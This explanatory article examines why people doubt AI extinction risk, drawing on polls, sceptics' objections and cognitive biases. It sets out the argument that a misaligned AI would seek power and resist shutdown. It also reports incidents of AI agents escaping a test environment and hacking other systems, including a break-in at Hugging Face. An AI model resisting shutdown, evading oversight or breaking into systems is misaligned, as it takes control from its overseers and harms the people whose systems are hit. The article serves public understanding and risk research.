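# Why people resist the idea that AI could cause human extinction, and what changes their minds

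## The claim, what it means to reject it, and what people think now

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future that is about as severe. Philosophers and computer scientists discussed the idea for decades before a small audience. It reached a much larger one in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were building advanced AI themselves. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen,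 which made it easy for people with quite different views to sign. Other researchers rejected it at once, some because they thought it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

The argument behind the statement is roughly as follows. Several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, including building better AI. Developers train such a system rather than writing its goals line by line, and they have no reliable way to check that it has ended up with the goals they wanted. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to gather power and resist shutdown. If it were also better than its makers at planning, persuasion and hacking, they might fail to stop it, and they would not get a second attempt. (People could also use AI to kill on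 a vast scale, for instance with an engineered pathogen, and many who speak of the risk mean both.) Every step of the main argument is open to dispute, but Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, finds it strong. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above ten per cent, and that his company did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more capable than people.

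### Four responses that pass for denial

Advocates who find the argument convincing sometimes say everyone else is in denial, though the people they describe this way have little in common.

Some people have never thought of AI as a possible cause of human extinction. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down three things likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. A year earlier, 17% of Britons had picked AI when the polling company YouGov showed them a list of possible causes. Rethink Priorities guesses that people may find the idea plausible only once somebody mentions it, or that they may have thought of it but feared looking silly. Neither explanation requires people to be in denial.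 Those who haven't come across the idea need information, while anyone embarrassed by it may need to hear that others take it seriously.

Others know the argument but think extinction is unlikely. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that forecasts of AI catastrophe are guesses influenced by people's wishes. She suspects that the lowest of the well-known estimates are closest to the truth. Explaining the argument again would not change her mind, which would take new evidence or a better defence of a disputed step. A psychologist who wants to explain her doubt has to show first that her stated reasons do not already explain it.

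Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, worries most that AI will take jobs, including his own. He can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. In *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he also brought up *Terminator* and did not dismiss it. Theusch already thinks AI is dangerous, but he ranks the threat to his income above a danger that seems vague to him. A message for him would have to connect the two or give him a reason to attend to the larger danger now.

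People who accept the claim but don't act on it are a different case again. On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to SmarterArticles, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Most causes with majority support never draw large crowds, so the turnout is weak evidence for the blog's view that majority belief in the danger is hollow. People may sincerely agree but see nothing useful to do. Theusch told his interviewer, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". More frightening information would not move him to act, but a concrete step he believed in might.

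### How many Americans agree

Pollsters questioned Americans about AI several times in September 2026, in the weeks after AI researchers and company heads publicly warned of the danger. The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news organisation POLITICO between 13 and 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, from the Russian news agency Interfax, adds that 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none and 15% could not say. Nearly two thirds of respondents therefore saw at least a moderate risk.

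Two weeks later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When the same respondents were asked which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, 52% chose people and 33% chose AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking mainly of criminals, terrorists or governments, and only secondarily of the loss of control at the centre of the experts' argument. Loss of control is still a common worry, though. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, as the Los Angeles Times reports, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

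The most quoted earlier figure comes from October 2025, when YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to the blog SmarterArticles, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The 53% can't be compared with POLITICO's 63% to show that belief rose after the September warnings, as the blog concludes, because the two polls asked different questions. Yahoo's respondents judged whether the destruction of humanity was likely, while POLITICO's judged whether there was at least a moderate risk of it. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

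Repeated questions are better evidence of change, and here they show concern rising among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. In the POLITICO poll, however, 17% of people on both the right and the left thought destruction almost certain.

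The newest figures from outside the United States come from Russia, where the magazine Naked Science and the polling firm Russian Field surveyed 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that over 60% consider fears of losing control of AI justified, though the two answers it combines, 18% and 41%, add up to 59%. Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated. Older Russians were the most worried, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, younger Americans were more concerned, so American data alone can't support a general theory of how age affects views of AI.

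### How many think of it unprompted, and where it ranks

All those respondents were reacting to an idea that a pollster had just presented to them. Since 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise awareness of the subject, has tried to find out how many people think of AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. It asks 300 American adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, to name three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years, in order of probability. It counts anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" as aware, but doesn't count "technology". The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest round, which followed the AI incidents of summer 2026.

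The upward trend is hard to doubt, but the exact level is much less certain. The Observatory puts little weight on the 34%, since some participants do not take the questions seriously and others contradict themselves. With 300 respondents, chance alone can move a result near 34% by about five points either way, and the latest rise of ten points could be as small as three or as large as seventeen. Paid online respondents may also have heard more about AI than other people. The question also doesn't measure how likely respondents think extinction is, since a person who lists AI third, after nuclear war and climate change, may think all three very unlikely.

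People can also name a danger without ranking it among the most important problems of the day. Pollsters call this ranking salience, and AI's was low before the American midterm elections of November 2026. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, and health care also ranked above it.

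AI does rank high in one survey, the yearly survey of American fears by Chapman University in California. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026) reports that 51.9% of some 1,200 respondents feared AI harming the political process, which put it third, and that 49.7% feared AI hurting the economy. Corrupt government officials ranked first, at 61.1%. The margin of error is 3.79 percentage points, so the order from third place to tenth is uncertain. And if, as Popular Science also reports, Chapman had never asked about AI before, its place in the top ten doesn't show that fear of AI has risen. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) adds fears about AI's effects on the environment, jobs and personal relationships, all within or close to the top 25. These are all nearer harms, meaning harms that have begun or that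 people expect soon, and neither outlet lists extinction among the AI fears.

### Why the questions give such different pictures

Poll respondents can say they are very concerned about AI, the price of eggs and the state of the roads without having to choose between them. Few issues can be salient, however, because ranking one first moves the others down. The midterm exit polls contain both kinds of answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called AI data centers a major factor in their vote, but data centers were not the issue that mattered most to them. Earlier CBS polling had traced hostility to data centers largely to their expected effects on the environment and resources, so the exit poll result doesn't show that extinction risk influenced votes.

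A list can also understate concern about AI. In March 2026, the polling company Gallup offered respondents sixteen categories of domestic worry, and health care led. AI was not one of the categories, so no respondent could have chosen it, yet SmarterArticles emphasizes its absence from the results.

Giving people a list also changes which dangers they pick. In the British comparison, AI's share nearly doubled, from 9% when people wrote their own answers to 17% when they chose from YouGov's options, while climate change's share fell from 58% to 38%. Rethink Priorities points out that nearly all its own respondents filled in three answers, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two on average, which should lower every share in the YouGov poll. AI's share rose anyway, which makes it more likely that the list had a particular effect on AI, either by suggesting the idea or by making it respectable.

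Probability estimates are even harder to interpret. In an earlier American survey, Rethink Priorities asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, but the most common was about 1%, so a headline could defensibly use either figure as the typical American's estimate. Part of the trouble is the percentage scale. A respondent who thinks the chance is one in a million can't easily express that in whole percentages, and one who has no idea may write 50%. Verbal answers such as "moderate risk" avoid false precision, but each respondent decides what the words mean.

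Specialists disagree too. The Irish Times compares two forecasts. In 2023 a group of nine expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In another study 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The first estimate is eighty times the second, but it was bound to be higher because it covers a longer period and a broader outcome. In the second study, changing only the outcome, from extinction to an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the population, raised the estimate more than fivefold, to 2.1%. Véliz concludes from the spread that we can learn little about the world from such predictions. She has a point about their precision, but if nobody knows the probability, we can't be confident that it is low, let alone zero.

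### How researchers test whether a message works

Polls describe opinion at one moment. To learn what changes it, researchers mostly use two designs.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to see different messages. One group might read an article about extinction from AI, while a control group reads about something unrelated or reads nothing. With enough people in each group, the groups should be similar in age, politics and prior worry, so if their answers differ afterwards, the article is the likely cause.

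In a before-and-after study, researchers question the same people before and after they receive a message, often without a control group. The design is cheap and shows how individuals' answers change. Without a control group, however, it cannot separate the effect of the message from the effects of other events. If someone had questioned Americans in early September 2026, shown them a film about AI, and questioned them again two weeks later, the news would have pushed their answers up with or without the film. Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. A control group accounts for the news, because both groups are exposed to it, but it helps less with this second problem, because only one group has seen the film.

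The effect size is the difference between the groups' averages. Researchers may give it in points, or divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary, to compare studies that use different scales. Suppose the control group rates its worry at 40 out of 100 on average and the readers of the article at 44, with a standard deviation of 25. The standardised effect is 4 divided by 25, or 0.16. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.16, about 56% of the readers would score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the article had no effect. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the four-point difference would be almost five points, so the researcher could not rule out that the article had no effect. With 1,000 in each group, the margin would fall to about two points.

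Researchers often take the second measurement only minutes after the message, so they need a later round of questions to show whether the effect lasts. What people say they will do is also weak evidence, because promising to write to a senator takes about as little effort as agreeing with a pollster. To measure mobilisation, which means getting people to act, researchers have to count the letters people send.

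## The reasons sceptics give, and when a psychological explanation is justified

In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26% disagreed. To find out why, it recruited 1,101 new American participants through Prolific, showed them the statement and asked whether they agreed and, briefly, why. Of these, 342 disagreed. One researcher sorted their comments by theme and a second checked the sorting. A comment that raised several objections counted under each.

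| Objection | Share of the 342 | What people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Climate change, nuclear war or pandemics are worse or more urgent |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Often a bare denial, sometimes with worry about other harms |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Present systems are too weak |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | People program AI, regulate it or can switch it off |
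| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Society should embrace it |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | It has no consciousness, emotions or independence |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Worried people have watched too many films |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | Two people raised this |

The most common objection is partly due to the wording of the statement, which puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to that comparison, but someone can do so and still want governments to reduce the risk. Fewer people denied the risk outright. The 23.4% who wrote that AI would not cause extinction were about 80 people, or 7% of all participants, though others may have thought the same without writing it. In an earlier survey by the same organisation, 13% put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

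People who said AI was not a threat yet often treated its present weakness as reason enough not to worry now. One complained that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. The conclusion follows only if AI won't become dangerous soon and people will have time to respond when it does. Respondents may well have believed both, but many didn't mention them. Another respondent had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. That is a fair reason to trust such predictions less, but it is weak evidence about systems that nobody could build in 1984.

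Some of the comments about control contain plain mistakes. Several people thought AI could do only what its makers had programmed it to do. One took the filters that block illegal and sexual content as proof that companies control their systems completely. Correct information might change these people's minds, and if it did, there would be no need to explain their views as denial.

Among people who disagreed, 43.3% of younger respondents mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older ones. Rethink Priorities found this while looking through the data for differences, and it did not weight its sample to match the American population, so the result needs confirming. It also warns that people may not know why they hold a view, and so may give a reason they thought of only when asked. Others may have several reasons, and would still disagree if someone addressed the one they gave.

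### What AI experts say

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people who work on AI how far they agreed with nine statements, some favourable to safety concerns and some hostile. (P(doom) is slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe.) He based the statements on the nine most common objections in 42 interviews with AI experts by another researcher, Vael Gates, using the language model Claude to pick out the objections. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

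Forty-three percent of the participants agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 42% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to worry about. Field defined AGI as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists. 37% expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own, and 35% thought people could always switch off a system that misbehaved. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least a fifth of the participants must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risk, so an expert who calls the risk overstated doesn't necessarily think it negligible.

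Field also asked how well participants knew some of the ideas behind the safety argument. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of a system to gather power and resist shutdown whatever its goal. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought people could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

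Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It may, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers in the sample averaged 1.57 on whether people overstate the risks, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. There were only about ten safety researchers, but because their answers were so different and they know their own field's vocabulary, they could produce much of a correlation as weak as −0.23. Only about 25 participants knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is roughly four people. A short reading on AI safety hardly changed anyone's answers, which is weak evidence against ignorance as the main cause.

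### Can anyone test or predict the danger?

The most common objections aren't necessarily the strongest. Michael Vermeer studies the security risks of new technologies at the research institute RAND. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he says forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they all involve untestable assumptions about how events would lead to it.

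Vermeer has tried to work out what those events would have to be. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how he and two colleagues asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. They started from the hypothesis that it couldn't. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It could also make the planet uninhabitable by having factories produce a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide.

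The team concluded that AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept working after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build such a system, perhaps by accident. He calls extinction very hard to achieve but not absurd. The Los Angeles Times column is more dismissive, reporting that the team thought the threat should probably be ruled out.

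Those who fear AI would dispute the first of the four requirements, arguing that a system need not aim to kill people because it could do so as a side effect of pursuing something else. The study leaves out a permanent loss of control, which would not require an AI to hunt down the last survivors.

Parts of the danger are testable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can measure progress in each of these abilities, and a stall would weaken the case for worry. But they can't safely test what a system able to overpower humanity would do.

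*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that this gap defeats the best-known version of the argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares give this good behaviour little weight because developers trained the systems to behave well. Barnett and his co-authors reply that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be trying to poison everyone.

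The comparison works well against anyone who is nearly certain of extinction, but less well against someone who is merely worried, because a system too weak to take over might behave well even if it would be dangerous once it was stronger. The prediction that a far more capable AI would be safe is just as hard to test in advance. One reader of the essay added that when researchers produce worrying behaviour in experiments, critics dismiss the experiments as artificial.

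Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, questions whether an attempt to make a deadly virus would succeed. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, and says that one piece out of place or one wrong temperature makes the whole thing fail. In the same article, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says a superintelligent AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus, and Soares suggests it could use an automated laboratory. Larsen and Soares describe who or what might do the work, but they don't address Xing's doubt about whether it would succeed.

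Véliz's complaint that forecasts of AI catastrophe are guesses is developed in more detail by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecasters can derive a probability from similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Scientists can calculate part of the risk from asteroids using physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are therefore left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use the resulting numbers to justify costly policies, such as limits on the open release of AI models.

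Their argument, like Véliz's, counts against low estimates as much as high ones. A government that does nothing because it puts the risk near zero is also relying on a number nobody can justify.

Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by predicting smaller events. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI causing losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, so the forecasts can build up a record. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives human estimates from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the general public 35%. For a catastrophe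 that killed over a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert said 2% if AI progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. A good record on the smaller events would make a forecaster more credible, but it wouldn't show that the same methods work for extinction.

### Would people stay in control?

The Los Angeles Times columnist thinks we should worry about the people who run AI systems, not the systems themselves. The columnist writes that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face because OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards to see what would happen. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, also blames the people who failed to make the tests safe.

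*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) calls this the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, selfishness or poor foresight. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and we have other good reasons to reduce them. So there is little need to spend much on studying how a superintelligent AI might take over.

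The last step doesn't follow. Society can work on human failings and takeover scenarios at the same time, and it may have to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the premise. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender could call that a human failing too, but then nearly every technological disaster comes down to human failings, and the premise isn't specific to AI. The Hugging Face break-in supports the view that people were at fault, but it isn't very reassuring, because the same people may make similar mistakes with more powerful systems.

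Other sceptics expect people to have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker says of a doomsday computer, "don't build one". Others point out that an AI would need access to weapons, that somebody could switch it off, and that it would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy.

Swoboda and colleagues think the chances that come after a superintelligence exists are poor. Such a system would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money, break into military networks, copy itself to other computers and make itself too useful to switch off. The chance to stop before building one is better, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then everyone able to build it would have to refrain. New abilities have surprised developers before. In 2023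 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause, and no leading company joined it. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the institute.)

More recent events support the sceptics a little, because they show that companies and governments do sometimes restrict AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and that on 12 June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of the company's models. The institute's forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a much larger one happened.

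Barnett and colleagues expect developers to be able to find and fix problems gradually, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, early and later versions of OpenAI's language model. They think AI will go through a long stage when it is hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, much like Microsoft today. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can only test their fixes on systems too weak to take over, and that the fixes then have to work the first time on a system that could. Much depends on how fast AI's abilities grow and whether problems appear early. If a system hides its faults until it is strong, developers will have less to correct during the long intermediate stage.

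Pinker rejects the idea of superintelligence that these replies depend on. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that newer models beat older ones at almost everything, and he cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. This is good evidence that AI's abilities tend to rise together, but it doesn't settle how much a very intelligent system could achieve without slow experiments.

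Informed people can therefore disagree about how testable the danger is, how fast AI will improve and how well institutions will respond. A sceptic who bases an argument on any of these points has given a reason, and the natural response is to answer it.

### When psychology is needed

Suppose a researcher doubts that AI is dangerous because her salary depends on building it. Her motive explains her doubt, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the critics being wrong. That interest doesn't affect whether their argument about testability is sound.

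Motives matter when we take somebody's word for something. If the researcher would have said AI was safe whatever the evidence, people who can't judge the evidence themselves should give her opinion less weight. Her motives don't weaken her arguments, though, because others can check those arguments without relying on her word.

People make the same mistake about those who believe in the risk. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that some entrepreneurs use the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, and that large AI companies have pressed governments to regulate their competitors. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* traces the alarm to a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Even if both are right about why the fear spread, refuting the argument for it would still require finding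 a faulty step.

A psychological explanation is justified when the reasons people give don't account for what they believe. If someone says AI is safe because we can switch it off, then accepts that we might not be able to and remains just as confident, the off switch was probably not the reason for their confidence. Another sign is that a person demands proof of danger but accepts assurances of safety without evidence. Across a group, doubt may correlate with something unrelated to the evidence, such as where people work. None of these signs is conclusive, since someone who gives up the off-switch argument, for example, may have other reasons for thinking AI is safe.

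Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes a response that may justify a psychological explanation. Its writer, who is sceptical of AI companies, noticed that critics, mostly left-leaning, were meeting new warnings with an automatic "I don't buy it". He thought the response fitted too easily with what they already assumed. Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, specifically rejected the timing in the same warnings but still found them disconcerting. His stated reason explains his view. The other critics' automatic response might come from group loyalty or from long experience of companies that exaggerate, and they would have to be questioned further to find out.

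### Four tests for a psychological explanation

People can easily think of a psychological explanation that fits those they disagree with. Four questions help separate the explanations supported by evidence from the rest.

A psychological effect can explain why people doubt that AI is dangerous only if other researchers can reproduce it. Psychologists have repeated some well-known experiments with more participants and failed to get the original result.

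A psychological mechanism that affects how people think about smoking or floods may not affect how they think about AI risk, because people know smokers and have seen floods. Until someone measures the mechanism and people's views of AI together, its role in those views is a guess.

One test of a psychological explanation is whether it predicts who doubts the risk. A reader of the Rethink Priorities study suggested that people look to others like themselves when deciding what to worry about, and that they take AI risk less seriously because most of those who warn of it are nerdy white men. If so, women should be more sceptical than men. David Moss, who wrote the study, replied that in the organisation's surveys women were more supportive than men of a pause in AI development and more inclined to expect harm. This counts against the simple version of the idea, though who gives the warning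 may still have some effect.

If wishes influence predictions, as Véliz told The Irish Times, they can influence believers as well as sceptics. Money could lead an employee of an AI company to play down a danger that threatens the product, or to play it up because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Ng uses financial motives to explain alarm, but they could also explain complacency. To find out whether a financial stake in AI makes people more or less likely to believe in the danger, a researcher would have to compare people who have one with people who don't, after both groups have seen the same evidence.

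## Judging a danger that has no precedent

People usually estimate probabilities using mental shortcuts, called heuristics, rather than calculating them. For example, they judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an instance of it. Heuristics usually give good answers quickly, but they also cause systematic errors, called biases. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, was one of the first to apply this research to human extinction. He described the experiments he cited as robust, but he wrote before psychologists began repeating famous studies on a large scale and found that they could not reproduce some of the results.

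In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drew up a shorter list, keeping only biases that he thought had held up when experiments were repeated. It includes optimism bias, insensitivity to scale and the illusion of control, which is the tendency to overrate one's own influence over events. He cited a review of 53 experiments on the illusion of control. Critch was thinking mainly of AI developers, who might not notice that their own system had become too powerful to stop. Both writers argued from experiments on other subjects that the same errors would distort judgements about extinction, so their lists are untested predictions about AI.

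### No extinction to remember

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether a word picked at random from an English text was more likely to begin with R or to have R as its third letter. R is more common as the third letter, but most people chose the first, because words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park". Yudkowsky also describes a study in which people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely matched how often two newspapers reported each cause of death.

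Many people who live on flood plains refuse insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. They seem to treat the worst flood they have experienced as the worst they need to prepare for. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction for the same reason. The nearest thing to a precedent is the eruption of the Toba volcano around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive, but it happened long before writing existed.

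In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) asks readers to imagine a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within fifty years. He thinks most people would reject it. People associate the word "nuclear" with bombs and meltdowns, while most think of AI as something that makes daily life a little easier. He expects that only a harmful incident, such as a long power cut, would make the danger feel real.

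Availability might also explain an odd result in the British survey described earlier, in which 25% of people named asteroids and other cosmic events as a likely cause of extinction and only 9% named AI. Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* that NASA puts the risk of an asteroid threatening human existence this century at essentially zero. But most people know that an asteroid helped wipe out the dinosaurs, which may make that kind of extinction easier to imagine. The survey didn't ask why people chose asteroids, so this is only a plausible guess.

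The closest thing to a test of the availability heuristic (judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind) on AI is a set of three online experiments by University of Zurich political scientists, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms or benefits. SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but that participants still worried much more about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. The heuristic could explain that result, but so could the stronger evidence for present harms. A proper test would have to make examples of a harm easier to recall without adding evidence for it.

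Availability can also make people worry too much. In *¿El fin de la humanidad por culpa de la IA?*, El Cronista's Spanish version of a September 2026 column, Soumaya Keynes advises readers to pause when talk of P(doom) gets louder, because people overestimate threats they hear a lot about. On the other hand, she says, readers may think little of a recent incident in which AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into other systems, because their own inboxes weren't hacked.

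### Resemblance to science fiction

Yudkowsky noticed that journalists writing about AI often cited the *Terminator* films as if they were a historical precedent. He explained this partly by availability and partly by anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the number or idea one starts from. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. People watched it stop at 15 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then guessed the percentage. The median guess was 25 among those who saw 15 and 45 among those who saw 65. Even absurd anchors work, as in another experiment where asking people to consider the year 1215 affected their guesses about when Einstein first visited the United States.

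Yudkowsky argues that if a random number can sway people's estimates, a whole film should have a larger effect. He may be right, but the people in these experiments estimated a quantity seconds after seeing a number, which is very different from judging a technology years after seeing a film.

It is also unclear whether films make people more worried or less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how to mobilise the public, that films help audiences imagine a loss of control but make it seem to belong with killer robots and superhero villains. They offer no experimental evidence for this. Of the Americans who told Rethink Priorities why they disagreed with the extinction statement, only 2.9% mentioned science fiction, though others may have been influenced by it without knowing. Ron Theusch, the truck driver from Minnesota, brought up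 *Terminator* without dismissing it. Researchers could find out cheaply which effect is stronger by showing people the same argument with and without a reference to the film.

### Growth by doubling

Exponential growth bias is the "tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", according to a definition quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. People with this bias see something doubling and expect it to keep adding the same amount. For example, if a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months, it grows by 1 in the first four months. Somebody who sees this may expect it to grow by 1 every four months after that.

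| Months | Doubling every four months | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 20 | 32 | 6 |
| 24 | 64 | 7 |

After two years the quantity is 64 times its original size, but a person projecting in a straight line would guess 7 times. That person would expect it to take 21 years to reach 64 times.

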